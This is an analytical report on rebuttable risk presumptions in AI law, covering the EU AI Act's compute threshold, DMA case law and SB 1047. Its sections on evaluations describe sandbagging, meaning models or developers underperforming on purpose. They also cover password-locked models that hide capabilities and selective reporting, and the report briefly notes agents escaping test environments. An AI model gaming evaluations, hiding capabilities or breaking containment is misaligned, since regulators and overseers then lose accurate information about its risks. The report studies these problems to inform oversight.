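# Rebuttable risk presumptions and the incentive to underperform on dangerous-capability evaluations

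## What is a rebuttable risk presumption, and who has to prove what?

A rebuttable risk presumption is a rule that treats something as dangerous once a simple fact about it is known, until someone produces enough evidence to the contrary. Regulators have long used such rules for pesticides and hazardous waste. The European Union now applies one to large AI models.

Suppose a company trains a language model using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, and the company owes extra safety duties. If the company thinks its model is large but mediocre, *Article 52* lets it send the European Commission test results to support that claim. But the classification stands unless the company can demonstrate that the model presents no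 systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models).

### Presumption, burden and standard

A presumption is a legal rule that one fact is taken as true once another is proved. In the standard example, once a party proves that she mailed a letter, the court presumes that it arrived. Mailing is the trigger and arrival is the presumed fact. "Rebuttable" means that the addressee may still show that the letter never came. In the AI case, the trigger is training compute, the total arithmetic used to train the model, and the presumed fact is a high level of capability. A model that exceeds the compute threshold receives a designation, the legal status that brings the extra duties.

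The burden of proof consists of two burdens. In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor distinguish the burden of production, which is the duty to offer some evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the decision-maker by the end or lose. In their example of a contract dispute, the plaintiff shows that he made an offer and that the defendant accepted it. The defendant replies that she was insane when she accepted. If she offers no evidence of insanity, she loses because she hasn't met the burden of production. If she offers some, but the evidence on the two sides is evenly balanced, she still loses because she also has the burden of persuasion.

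Different parties can carry the two burdens. In a murder trial, the accused has to produce some evidence of self-defence, but the prosecution then has to persuade the court that the accused did not act in self-defence.

Some presumptions shift only the burden of producing evidence, while others also shift the burden of persuasion. Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which *Section 2.13 Federal Rules of Evidence Approach* (2014) reprints, requires the other side to produce evidence against a presumption but leaves the burden of persuasion with whoever had it before. Under a rule like that, a developer could submit one respectable test report, and a regulator who carried the burden of persuasion from the start would then have to prove the danger. The EU rule is harder on developers because the wording of Article 52 requires the company to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk,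 which puts both burdens on it.

A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how convincing the evidence must be. Civil courts require a claim to be more probable than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Very little evidence is enough to meet the burden of production. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", a phrase that sets no numerical threshold and matches none of the familiar courtroom standards.

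### Why regulators use a crude trigger with an exit

A regulator would presumably prefer to regulate risk itself, but compute is easier to measure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a company can calculate it from a model's specifications and estimate it before training starts, and that the firms renting out the chips can verify it without seeing the model's design. But compute is an imprecise proxy for risk. It correlates with a model's loss (its error on the data), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and all three correlations are loose. Lawmakers acknowledged this in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, which describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability.

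The approximation errs in both directions. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Out-Law, a legal news service, that large numbers of models probably exceed the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities are also within reach with less compute. A right of rebuttal releases harmless models that exceed the threshold, but to reach dangerous models below it, a regulator needs another power, such as the Commission's power to designate a model on its own initiative.

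Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that crossing the threshold should trigger relatively light duties, such as notification and testing, and that finer measurements should then decide which burdensome safeguards the developer needs. Precautions that turn out to be unnecessary can be dropped.

This seemingly sensible arrangement may let a developer rebut the presumption with a measure that is easier to manipulate than the one that triggered it. Heim and Koessler argue for compute partly because developers can hardly game it, since training with less compute generally produces a worse model. They note that a developer might be able to adjust a benchmark score to avoid regulation without making the model much less capable, yet test scores are the natural evidence for a rebuttal.

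### Two errors, and how the burden chooses between them

A regulator deciding on a rebuttal can err by keeping a harmless model under duties, which costs the developer money and may delay a useful product, or by releasing a dangerous model from those duties, in which case the harm falls mostly on people other than the developer.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, express the choice of presumption as a statistical test. Let *g*(*f*) measure how far a model *f* exceeds what the rule permits, so that *f* complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. An auditor who presumes compliance starts from the hypothesis *g*(*f*) ≤ 0, and one who presumes non-compliance starts from *g*(*f*) > 0. In both cases, the auditor rejects the starting hypothesis only if the evidence against it is strong, and failing to reject it does not confirm it.

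Suppose a regulator counts a model as dangerous if it can break into a given type of computer system in at least one attempt in ten. The developer reports 20 independent attempts, all failures. A model that succeeds exactly one time in ten would fail 20 times running with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the standard of proof is at most a 5% chance of releasing such a model, 20 failures are too few to show that the model is safe. They are no evidence of danger either, since no attempt succeeded. On this evidence, a regulator who presumes danger would therefore keep the duties in place, while one who presumes harmlessness would not impose them. At 29 failures, the probability drops below 5% and the developer wins under either presumption. A stricter standard of 1% would require 44 failures.

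The burden of proof also affects how much evidence is produced. Cen and Alur discuss a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, the employer does best by handing over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes that it is unfair, withholding data leaves that presumption unrebutted, so the employer has a reason to supply data.

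Much of the case for making developers carry the burden of proof is that they know the most about their models. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows this argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* litigation at the International Court of Justice, which said that the party threatening the damage may hold most of the information about it. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a series of AI proposals share the logic that companies know more about their models than regulators do and should bear the risk of demonstrating compliance. This is a strong argument for getting evidence from developers, but it does less to ensure that the evidence is good. The party that knows the most about a model is also best placed to pick tests the model will fail, and under a presumption of risk the developer wants it to fail.

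### Dangerous-capability evaluations and elicitation

Dangerous-capability evaluations check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks so that they don't have to test the harmful act itself, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model can do them, the developer holds back the release, or stops training, until it has dealt with the risk. For hacking, a typical proxy is a capture-the-flag exercise, a security-training puzzle in which the player has to get past a system's defences or find hidden information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies and governments already base release decisions partly on such evaluations.

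A rebuttal reverses this procedure and offers failure on the proxy as evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart show that this inference needs several assumptions, including that a model which fails the proxy could not manage the real task by another route, and that the testers got the best performance out of the model. Getting that performance is called elicitation, and it makes a surprisingly large difference.

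Testers can rewrite the prompts, allow more computing time per answer, or give the model tools such as a command line. They can build scaffolding, software that lets the model plan, act and try again, or train the model further on the kind of task being tested. They can also allow more attempts. A model that solves a puzzle one time in ten has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve independent tries, so the same model can look weak or strong depending on how the testers count. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers. OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts per task in some hacking tests, and Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50. The comparison found no mention of elicitation methods for five of the eight.

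A model that refuses to explain how to culture a virus may well be able to explain it. Some evaluators therefore test "helpful-only" versions of models, which haven't had the training that produces refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this practice as a way to make evaluations less likely to understate what a model can do.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found that, on certain tasks in which a model acts over many steps, results depended much more on elicitation than on the model version. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 20. Testing with too little elicitation is called under-elicitation, and it produces a score that understates the model's capability.

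A score is a lower bound, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) puts it, because somebody with better software or more compute may get more out of the model than its developer did. A success shows that the model can do the task in the test, but a failure shows only that these testers, with these methods, did not get it to succeed. A developer who wants to rebut a presumption needs an upper bound, but the Singapore document states that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks. The realistic aim is to match the effort that likely attackers would make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave half marks to a developer that promised elicitation to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", because the developer had not tied its methods to what attackers could do.

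### Four reasons for a low score

In the earlier example of the developer with 20 failed break-ins, the model may really be unable to break in. If so, the developer should be allowed to release it.

Honest under-elicitation can happen when competent testers give the model too little time or don't think of a tool that a criminal would have tried first.

The remaining explanations involve sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. In developer sandbagging, the company arranges the low score. It might set a computing budget it knows is too small, or train the model to fail on questions that look like the test. In model sandbagging, the model underperforms without anyone at the company arranging it. This is plausible because O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes frontier models that can very reliably tell tests from real use, and some that reason about how to respond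 strategically. Technical papers mostly use "sandbagging" for the model's behaviour, whatever its cause. When a company has trained the model to conceal what it can do, "developer sandbagging" is the better name, because the company is the party a regulator can hold responsible.

Selective reporting is a related problem. A company that runs several tests, versions or attempts and discloses only the ones that suit it can mislead a regulator even if every score it reports is accurate.

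All of these can look identical in the reported results. A multiple-choice test sometimes offers a clue, because a respondent who does not know the answers scores at chance, and scoring well below chance requires knowledge. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from neuropsychologists who look for feigned impairment, but the small language models in the study, when told to underperform, shifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. No statistic separates honest under-elicitation from developer sandbagging, because the difference is one of intent. An engineer who stops improving the prompts once the score looks comfortably low may not know which of the two she is doing.

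### Removing a capability and hiding it

A developer can also try to earn its release by changing the model. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as knowledge of dangerous pathogens. If it works, the later low score reflects real inability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that shallow unlearning may instead leave a model that underperforms but keeps the capability. Such a case fits none of the four reasons neatly, since the developer meant well but the capability is still hidden.

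For their experiments, the researchers built models that hide a capability on purpose. These models do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password. With the password they perform fully, which shows that they had the skill all along. An outside evaluator without the password sees only the low score.

In practice, a capability counts as removed rather than hidden if bringing it back takes about as much work as teaching it to a similar model that never had it. No removal is strictly final, because someone who holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) could probably teach it the skill again with enough data and computing time. But if bringing the capability back takes only a clever prompt and an afternoon of further training, the developer has hidden it, whatever it intended, and a regulator who accepts the rebuttal has cleared a dangerous model. A developer that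 runs the model only on its own servers can at least watch for the capability's return, but it can't do this once the weights are free to download. For that reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers of open-weight models do their elicitation testing before release.

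## How can a developer contest a risk classification under the EU AI Act?

A developer that puts a model on the EU market (a "provider" in the Act) contests the classification by including its arguments when it notifies the European Commission of the model. Under Article 52, the notification is due within two weeks of the day the model passes 10²⁵ FLOP or the day the provider learns that it will, so the provider often has to file before the model exists.

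The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, does not seem to have changed this procedure. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks new and amended passages, and none are in Article 52.

### Filing before there is a model to test

Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines. Companies allocate compute for large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before training starts and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

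Suppose a company decides in January to train a model with 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP from March to June. It must notify the Commission in January, giving the compute estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it reached that estimate. If it expects the model to be mediocre, it must also argue this in January.

The evidence can therefore be a forecast. The Commission accepts "actual or forecasted benchmark results", for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from small training runs to a large one. A forecast is easier to skew than a test score because outsiders can't test a model that hasn't been trained yet. But the finished model's results will eventually show whether the forecast was right.

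A company whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep tracking its training compute. The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as a single model, including later fine-tuning and updates after release, so further training can push a model over the threshold. A company that adapts another company's model can also become a provider, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

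### What the provider has to show

The presumption concerns "high-impact capabilities", and the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to those capabilities. A provider that shows its model lacks them has therefore also shown that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines treat this as the natural argument for a provider that thinks the presumption is wrong for its model.

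The Commission strongly advises providers to send any other information relevant to capability along with benchmark results. Its examples are the model's architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the data curation and training methods, the kinds of input and output, the tools the model is likely to use and how much text it can take in. The examples do not include elicitation, so a provider can follow the advice fully without disclosing how many attempts the model had at each task or how much work went into the prompts.

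The Commission has one check on a suspiciously low score. It considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold that triggers the presumption, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one with the same scores and ten times the compute. The developer of the second model should be able to explain why so much compute produced a mediocre model.

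### General ability instead of specific danger

The main route out of the classification depends on general ability, because the Act compares the model's capabilities with "those recorded in the most advanced models". Whether the model can help someone grow a pathogen or break into a network has little bearing on the result. A model that is very good at virology but trails the leaders on most benchmarks could therefore escape the classification by this route, while a leading model that is very bad at virology could not.

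The worry about dangerous-capability evaluations therefore applies only awkwardly to the EU procedure. A developer that wants to use the procedure has to look mediocre in general. Evaluations of specific dangers matter mainly afterwards, as part of the duties of providers whose models remain in the class.

In principle, a provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. A model's failure on a pathogen evaluation might support that argument, but the Commission's guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed. They rule out arguments based on mitigations, whether already in place or only planned, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing. The provider can, however, count those safeguards towards meeting its duties.

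A filing that relies on refusal training or on filters for dangerous questions will therefore fail. The developer must instead make an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do the harmful thing even with every safeguard removed. Safeguards and inability will sometimes be hard to tell apart. A company that kept pathogen research out of its training data could describe this as a mitigation or as a fact about the model's knowledge, and the Commission lists data curation among the facts it wants developers to provide.

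### A bar that moves

The Commission judges whether a model is among the "most advanced" by comparing it with others at the time of notification, and it expects the standard to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. A model that would have ranked among the best in early 2025 could fall well short of that standard if its developer notified the Commission at the end of 2026.

The weakness of a relative bar is that the harm a model can do does not depend on how it compares with other models. A model that can break into a hospital's network keeps that ability when a competitor releases a better one. One can argue that a weaker model adds little danger once stronger ones are on the market, since attackers would use the stronger ones and defenders have them too. I find this only partly convincing as a defence of the rule, because the stronger models come with safeguards and monitoring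 that the weaker one may lack.

A developer can also avoid the classification without hiding anything if the most advanced models have improved enough since it planned its own. The Commission can adjust the compute threshold and add its own benchmarks through delegated acts (secondary rules that it adopts under powers in the Act), so both the trigger and the test may change in a few years.

### While the Commission decides, and afterwards

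While the Commission considers a provider's arguments against the classification, the provider must still evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

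Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and lets it see the file and respond. The Commission gives reasons whether it accepts or rejects the rebuttal.

If the Commission accepts a provider's challenge, its guidelines say the decision will require the provider to notify it again if the underlying facts change substantially, or if the provider's information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then change its acceptance to a rejection. These conditions cover most of the conduct relevant to this report, since sandbagging by a developer makes the information misleading and selective reporting makes it incomplete. Even an honest developer would have to notify the Commission again if its engineers later found a way to get much more capability out of the model.

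A wrongly accepted rebuttal can be reversed only if someone discovers the mistake. The provider has to report against itself, and once it is released from the systemic-risk duties, it no longer owes the Commission the model evaluations most likely to expose the mistake. The consequences of discovery are also unclear. Under the guidelines, the model "becomes" one with systemic risk after a reversal, which suggests that the duties start then. If so, a developer whose misleading rebuttal is discovered after a year still saves a year of compliance costs, unless the Commission finds grounds to fine it.

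### Designation and reassessment

Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission assesses whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of business users. It can designate models below the compute threshold and models it previously released from the classification.

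If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate its model under Article 52(1), the duties apply retroactively from when the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine under Article 101.

A provider designated under Article 52(4) can request reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, so better arguments for the original case are not enough. An obvious new reason would be that the most advanced models have since become more capable.

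Oddly, Article 52(5) offers this reassessment only to providers designated under Article 52(4). The text gives no such right to a provider that crossed the compute threshold and had its arguments rejected under Article 52(3). That provider can go to court, but other companies' experience with a very similar law suggests that litigation is slow and that the outcome will depend largely on the evidence the provider filed at the start.

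### The same words in the Digital Markets Act

That law is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU adopted in 2022 to restrain the largest online platforms. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" once it passes certain size thresholds. The thresholds for a service's importance to businesses are 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Article 3(5) lets a company that has passed all the DMA's thresholds present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally," it is not a gatekeeper. Article 52(2) of the AI Act uses the same words.

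The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act borrow more from the DMA than the Act itself does. Under Article 3(5) of the DMA, a company's arguments must "manifestly call into question" the presumption. Article 52 of the AI Act has no "manifestly", but the Commission says in its guidelines that it will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The guidelines' sentence on the burden of producing evidence also follows a recital of the DMA almost word for word. Court rulings on the DMA are therefore the best available guide to how a dispute over an AI model might go.

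The main ruling so far is the General Court of the European Union's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024). In July 2023, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, notified the Commission that it met at least most of the thresholds but argued that it was not a gatekeeper. The Commission rejected its arguments that September. ByteDance sued, claiming that it only had to raise doubts or offer evidence that looked adequate at first sight. The court held that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a higher standard. The arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, though they need not conclusively refute it.

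The phrase has a different effect in each law. Under the DMA, a company that meets the standard normally gets a market investigation, a second and more thorough stage in which the Commission examines whether the company really is a gatekeeper. Article 52 of the AI Act has no second stage, so if the Commission applies its guidelines as written, an argument that would only get a platform a closer look could free an AI model from the systemic-risk classification. A stricter reading is also possible, because Article 52(3) refers to a provider that "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, and demonstrating that a risk is absent takes more than calling its presence into question. It is uncertain which reading the courts would prefer.

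### Why TikTok's arguments failed

ByteDance first pointed out that its turnover in the EU was below the DMA's threshold of €7.5 billion a year, and that it passed the alternative test, a market value of €75 billion, mainly because of its business in China. The General Court found that the Commission had been wrong to dismiss the low turnover as irrelevant. But the mistake did not change the result, because ByteDance could spend money earned in China on growing in Europe. If cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, ByteDance had to prove it.

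ByteDance also argued that, unlike Meta or Google, it had no "ecosystem" of connected services to hold its users. The court rejected this argument because ByteDance had asserted it without evidence. The court accepted that a company rebutting a presumption need not take "excessive or unrealistic steps", but ByteDance could have listed its services in the EU and explained how they were related, and it was in the best position to do so. An AI developer that reported a low score but withheld its test methods could face the same criticism.

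The court also considered evidence that TikTok's users were not locked in. About 82% of them also used Instagram and 77% also used Facebook. The court objected that these figures did not show how much time people spent on each network. It also objected that users of every large network behaved in much the same way, so the argument would have exempted nearly all of those networks. In an AI case, the second objection would also apply to a benchmark on which every model does badly, since a low score on it cannot distinguish a mediocre model from a leading one.

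The argument closest to the AI Act's test concerned relative size. ByteDance pointed out that TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram, but it was still about half their size, with 125 million users in the EU in 2022, and growing fast. In court, ByteDance added a calculation in which TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined users of nine platforms. The judges refused to consider this figure because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission, and they noted that some of the nine, such as YouTube, were not social networks.

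ByteDance also made arguments about the DMA's purposes, but according to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*, the Commission was right to disregard them because they had nothing to do with the thresholds. The court accepted that qualitative evidence can rebut a presumption based on figures, provided it relates directly to what the figures are supposed to indicate.

The refusal of late evidence could badly hurt an AI provider. If a company files a forecast in January and has real test results in June, a court might consider only the forecast. There is a reasonable argument against applying this rule to the AI Act. The General Court justified it by the need to designate gatekeepers quickly, and the AI Act puts the Commission under no comparable time pressure. A court worried about safety might still keep the rule to make providers submit their best evidence at the start.

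### The appeal

ByteDance appealed, and the Court of Justice heard the case on 12 May 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* reports that ByteDance argued that Article 3(5) contains two tests, which the General Court had wrongly merged. The stricter test, which includes the word "exceptionally", would apply to a company seeking to escape designation altogether. A company seeking only a market investigation would need arguments that are supported by evidence and relevant to the presumption, but not necessarily conclusive.

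The Commission answered that there is one standard and that the burden stays with the company throughout, including during a market investigation. Its lawyer, Mislav Mataija, told the judges that ByteDance was trying to pass TikTok off as "a small upstart" (Courthouse News, *TikTok tells Europe’s top court it isn’t Big Tech royalty*).

ByteDance's position seems fair: a company should be able to raise a serious question first and prove its case later, because it gets one chance to file and can hardly know how much evidence the regulator will want. Wolters Kluwer's commentator finds this reasonable but doubts that the choice between the two readings would change the standard much in practice.

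On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court, sided with the Commission on the main point, proposing to dismiss the appeal and keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard (Schrepel 2026, *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). He said a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", and called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" unfortunate. As companies had wanted, he also said that the Commission cannot reject arguments that meet the standard without opening a market investigation, even though the DMA says only that it "may" open one.

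Schrepel criticizes the position this leaves companies in. He searched 1,061 competition judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one, the ByteDance judgment. In an ordinary competition case, the authority has to prove its case and the company can bring new evidence to court. Under the DMA, the burden of proof falls on the company, which cannot bring new evidence to court. He attributes this to the design of the law, not to a mistake by Biondi. Biondi's opinion does not bind the Court, but if the judges follow it, an AI provider can expect to need much more than reasonable doubt to rebut the presumption.

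Court challenges can take years, and few AI models stay on the market long enough for such a late victory to be useful. More than three years passed between TikTok's designation and Biondi's opinion, and the General Court refused in February 2024 to suspend the designation while the case was pending. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) reports that the General Court annulled Meta's designation for Facebook Marketplace in June 2026, a year after the Commission had withdrawn it.

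### The services that got out

Some companies did rebut the DMA's presumption. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser without a market investigation. It opened investigations into Apple's iMessage and into Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service, and designated none of the four. Wolters Kluwer notes that every company that reached the investigation stage avoided designation for the service concerned, so the main obstacle has been the first filing. That may be only because the Commission investigates when it already expects the company to win.

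Microsoft supplied a kind of evidence that ByteDance never did. Its figures showed that Bing accounted for 3.6% of search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, while Edge had 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. The equivalent for an AI provider would be evidence that its model scores far below the leading models on tests used across the industry. But the two cases differ in who holds the data. Other firms also measure browser use, so Microsoft could not easily make Edge look smaller than it was. A developer that reports its model's score on an internal test, or a forecast of that score, may be the only party that has measured it.

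Third parties can also challenge a release. Opera, which makes a rival browser, asked the General Court to overturn the Commission's February 2024 decision on Edge. *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Opera lost on 2 September 2026. Opera knew about the decision and had a commercial reason to fight it, but anyone who might want to contest an AI model's release from its classification would first have to know that the Commission had granted it.

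### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set 2 August 2026 as the start of its enforcement powers over these models. In the year before that, the Commission preferred to cooperate with providers, particularly those that had signed its voluntary Code of Practice. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

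The first reported inquiries concern safety failures. According to The Next Web, the Commission had by mid-October asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts this kind of testing as research. These cases are unlikely to settle what a provider must prove to rebut its classification, because both companies' models are among the most capable in the world and neither company is an obvious candidate for a rebuttal.

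Rebuttals may be hard for outsiders to follow. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It does not require the Commission to publish providers' arguments or its decisions on them. If the Commission publishes only what Article 52 requires, outsiders will have to infer which developers' rebuttals succeeded by looking at which models are missing from the list.

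## Which other AI rules and company policies let evidence change a developer's duties?

Article 52 has counterparts in other laws and in the largest developers' own safety policies. These counterparts differ in what triggers the duties, who decides whether a developer is exempt, what evidence counts, and whether the duties apply while that decision is pending.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides on the exit | Evidence that counts | Duties meanwhile |
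|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 (large models) | Over 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | European Commission | Benchmark results, forecasts, facts about the design | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) (sensitive uses such as hiring) | The use is on a list | The provider | What the system is meant to do | No |
| California's SB 1047, March 2024 version (never law) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or similar performance | The developer, under penalty of perjury | Anything that reasonably excludes a hazardous capability | Yes, until the developer can certify |
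| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; the heavier duties also require revenue over $500 million | Nobody; there is no exit | None | Yes |
| Company safety frameworks | The company's own capability thresholds | The company | The company's own tests and judgment | Depends on the framework |

### The exit a provider grants itself

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems built for sensitive purposes as well as large models. Annex III lists these purposes, including screening job applicants, marking students' work, scoring credit and examining asylum applications. A system built for a listed purpose counts as "high-risk", which gives its developer duties such as technical documentation and quality management.

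Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four conditions, any one of which is enough: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A program that converts CVs into a common format could probably qualify. But a listed system that profiles people, such as a program that builds a profile of each applicant and ranks them, is always high-risk.

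The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies. Article 6(4) requires it to document its assessment before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. Unlike a provider under Article 52, it doesn't need approval, so there is no waiting period during which it owes the high-risk duties.

A low test score does little to help a company qualify for this exit, which depends on what the system is for. Companies may instead be tempted to understate the product's role. For example, a company could sell a tool that effectively picks the shortlist as one that merely "prepares" the recruiter's decision. This is easier to catch than a capability test with too little elicitation, because customers can see what the tool does.

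In November 2025 the Commission proposed to end the duty to register systems that providers had themselves judged not to be high-risk. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council restored the duty but simplified what must be registered. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* shows that the 2026 amendments did not change Article 6(3) or 6(4). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the simplification in an annex, deleting two items from the information that these providers must register, including a short summary of the grounds on which the provider considers its system not to be high-risk.

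That saves a little effort, but outsiders lose quite a lot. The database will still show which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but only the authorities can demand the file containing the reasoning.

If an authority has good reason to doubt how a provider classified its system, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* requires the authority to evaluate the system. If the classification was wrong, the provider must bring the system into compliance by a date the authority sets or face a fine. A provider that misclassified its system "in order to circumvent" the rules faces a fine for the misclassification itself. It seems right to treat an honest mistake more gently than deliberate misclassification, but the authority must then establish the provider's motive. A regulator would have the same difficulty telling honest under-elicitation from developer sandbagging.

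Nobody knows yet how well this works, because the duties for Annex III systems don't start until 2 December 2027. The Act required guidelines explaining the exit by 2 February 2026, but the Commission didn't open a consultation on a draft until 19 May, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

### California's limited duty exemption

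In 2024 California's legislature considered an exit based on whether a model had dangerous capabilities, which is closer to this report's subject than either of the EU's exits. The bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, and models that could be expected to perform about as well.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses the March 2024 version of the bill. That version required developers to determine, before training a covered model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The bill's examples of hazardous capabilities included helping to create a weapon that causes mass casualties and enabling cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage.

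The bill set a high standard for elicitation. A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or modified the model, and the developer also had to allow a reasonable margin for safety. A developer could not have met this standard with a poor score from a lightly prompted model. The EU guidelines on Article 52 contain no comparable standard.

A developer that could make the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury and send it, with its basis, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that couldn't make it was still allowed to train the model if no unreasonable risk remained, but had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and follow a written safety protocol. After training, the developer had to test the model and could then certify the determination and submit its methods and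 results.

Another clause treated a developer that had wrongly cleared a model in good faith as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This rewarded developers for admitting errors, but the deadline meant it didn't help a developer that discovered a new elicitation technique a year after release, which is when such discoveries tend to matter.

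The exemption became easier to obtain as the bill was amended. An April amendment to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) named it the "limited duty exemption" and let developers decide whether to seek it. A further amendment replaced the duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability with a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had none. Both phrases are vague, but "reasonable assurance" sounds easier to satisfy.

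According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a model could also qualify for exemption by comparison with one that was already exempt or outside the bill. Its developer had to project that it would score lower on benchmarks and have no greater capabilities. Unlike the EU's moving threshold, this test compared a model with ones presumed harmless, which makes more sense if the concern is absolute danger. But developers could have used one mistaken exemption to justify a series of others.

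The California Chamber of Commerce objected that SB 1047 required developers to assess a model before training it, even though they have to train a model to test it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes the Chamber's complaint that the bill "effectively places developers in a perpetual catch-22" and prevents them from training frontier models altogether. This was an exaggeration, at least for the March version, which let developers train under safeguards and seek the exemption afterwards. But the Chamber had a point about the first certification, which could rest only on a forecast.

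The committee itself objected that the bill was based on the assumption that models above the compute threshold are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them fully. This is a weak argument against rebuttal because the threshold is only a proxy, and the committee conceded in the same analysis that models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP "may end up being completely harmless". Its remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold for everyone from 2027. This has an advantage over individual exemptions because no developer can obtain a general change just by getting a low score on its own model.

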